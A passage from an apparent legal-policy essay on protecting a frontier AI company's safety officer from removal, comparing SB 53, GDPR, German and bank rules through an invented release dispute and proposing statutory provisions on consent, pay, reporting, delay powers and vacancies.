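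In Germany the slides would help the company much less, because an innocent motive isn't a just cause, as the Leistritz case shows. Under the bank rule they would matter only as far as they persuaded the directors, who could also approve the removal without seeing them.

Protection under SB 53 also depends on what the officer writes. The letter of 1 March probably counts as a protected report, because in it the officer warns of a catastrophic danger and identifies a promise the company is about to break. If the officer had written only that the tests were rather superficial, they might have no claim in California. A rule like the GDPR's would still apply, since giving that opinion is part of the job.

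As the last column shows, the model is released on 15 April under four of the five rules, probably before a judge has read the file. Only the bank rule brings the dispute to people who can stop the release in time, and it doesn't require them to do so. Legislators who want the objection itself to have an effect would have to write a separate rule.

### What a statute would have to settle

A legislature that required board consent to remove a safety officer could specify a majority of the independent directors, as the SEC does for fund compliance chiefs, and require the company to give the regulator its reasons. It could also delay the removal by, say, 30 days. The rule would have to cover abolishing the post, reducing its duties and pressuring the officer to resign, or companies will use those methods instead.

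The officer needs a salary that competes with research jobs and doesn't rise with each launch. Paying in cash is the simplest way to do this. If the company pays in shares, the law could require them to keep vesting after the officer is removed, so that the chief executive can't threaten the officer with their loss. The independent directors should probably set the officer's pay.

The officer could report to the chief executive, to the board or to both, as American bank CROs do. Reporting only to the board keeps the officer independent, but it may also leave them uninformed, because executives stop consulting someone they regard as an inspector. Reporting to both, with regular private meetings with the directors, seems the better compromise. This arrangement also needs a rule on whether the officer may hold another job.

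**Power to delay.** A permanent veto would make the officer jointly responsible for every release, which is hard to reconcile with independence. A short delay is easier to defend. The officer might be able to hold a release for 14 days while the board considers a written objection, and the board would have to record its reasons if it went ahead. In the invented case, the directors would have learned of the unfinished tests by mid-March. Some delays will be mistaken, though, and losing two weeks is expensive when a competitor is about to launch.

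**Route to the regulator.** As OpenAI's dispute with its three researchers suggests, the officer should know in advance which authority to contact and what may be disclosed. Legislators would also have to decide whether to permit or require the officer to report certain disagreements. A requirement makes it harder to treat the officer as disloyal, but colleagues may tell the officer less if they know that everything serious goes to the government. The agency also needs staff who can understand the reports.

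Requiring a post doesn't keep it filled, as the vacancy at Silicon Valley Bank showed. A statute could set a deadline for filling the post, name a deputy who takes over with the same protection, and forbid major releases while the post is vacant. The ban on releases is severe, and it might tempt a company to appoint the first agreeable candidate it finds. But it would have stopped the invented company from releasing the model on 15 April after abolishing the post on 22 March.
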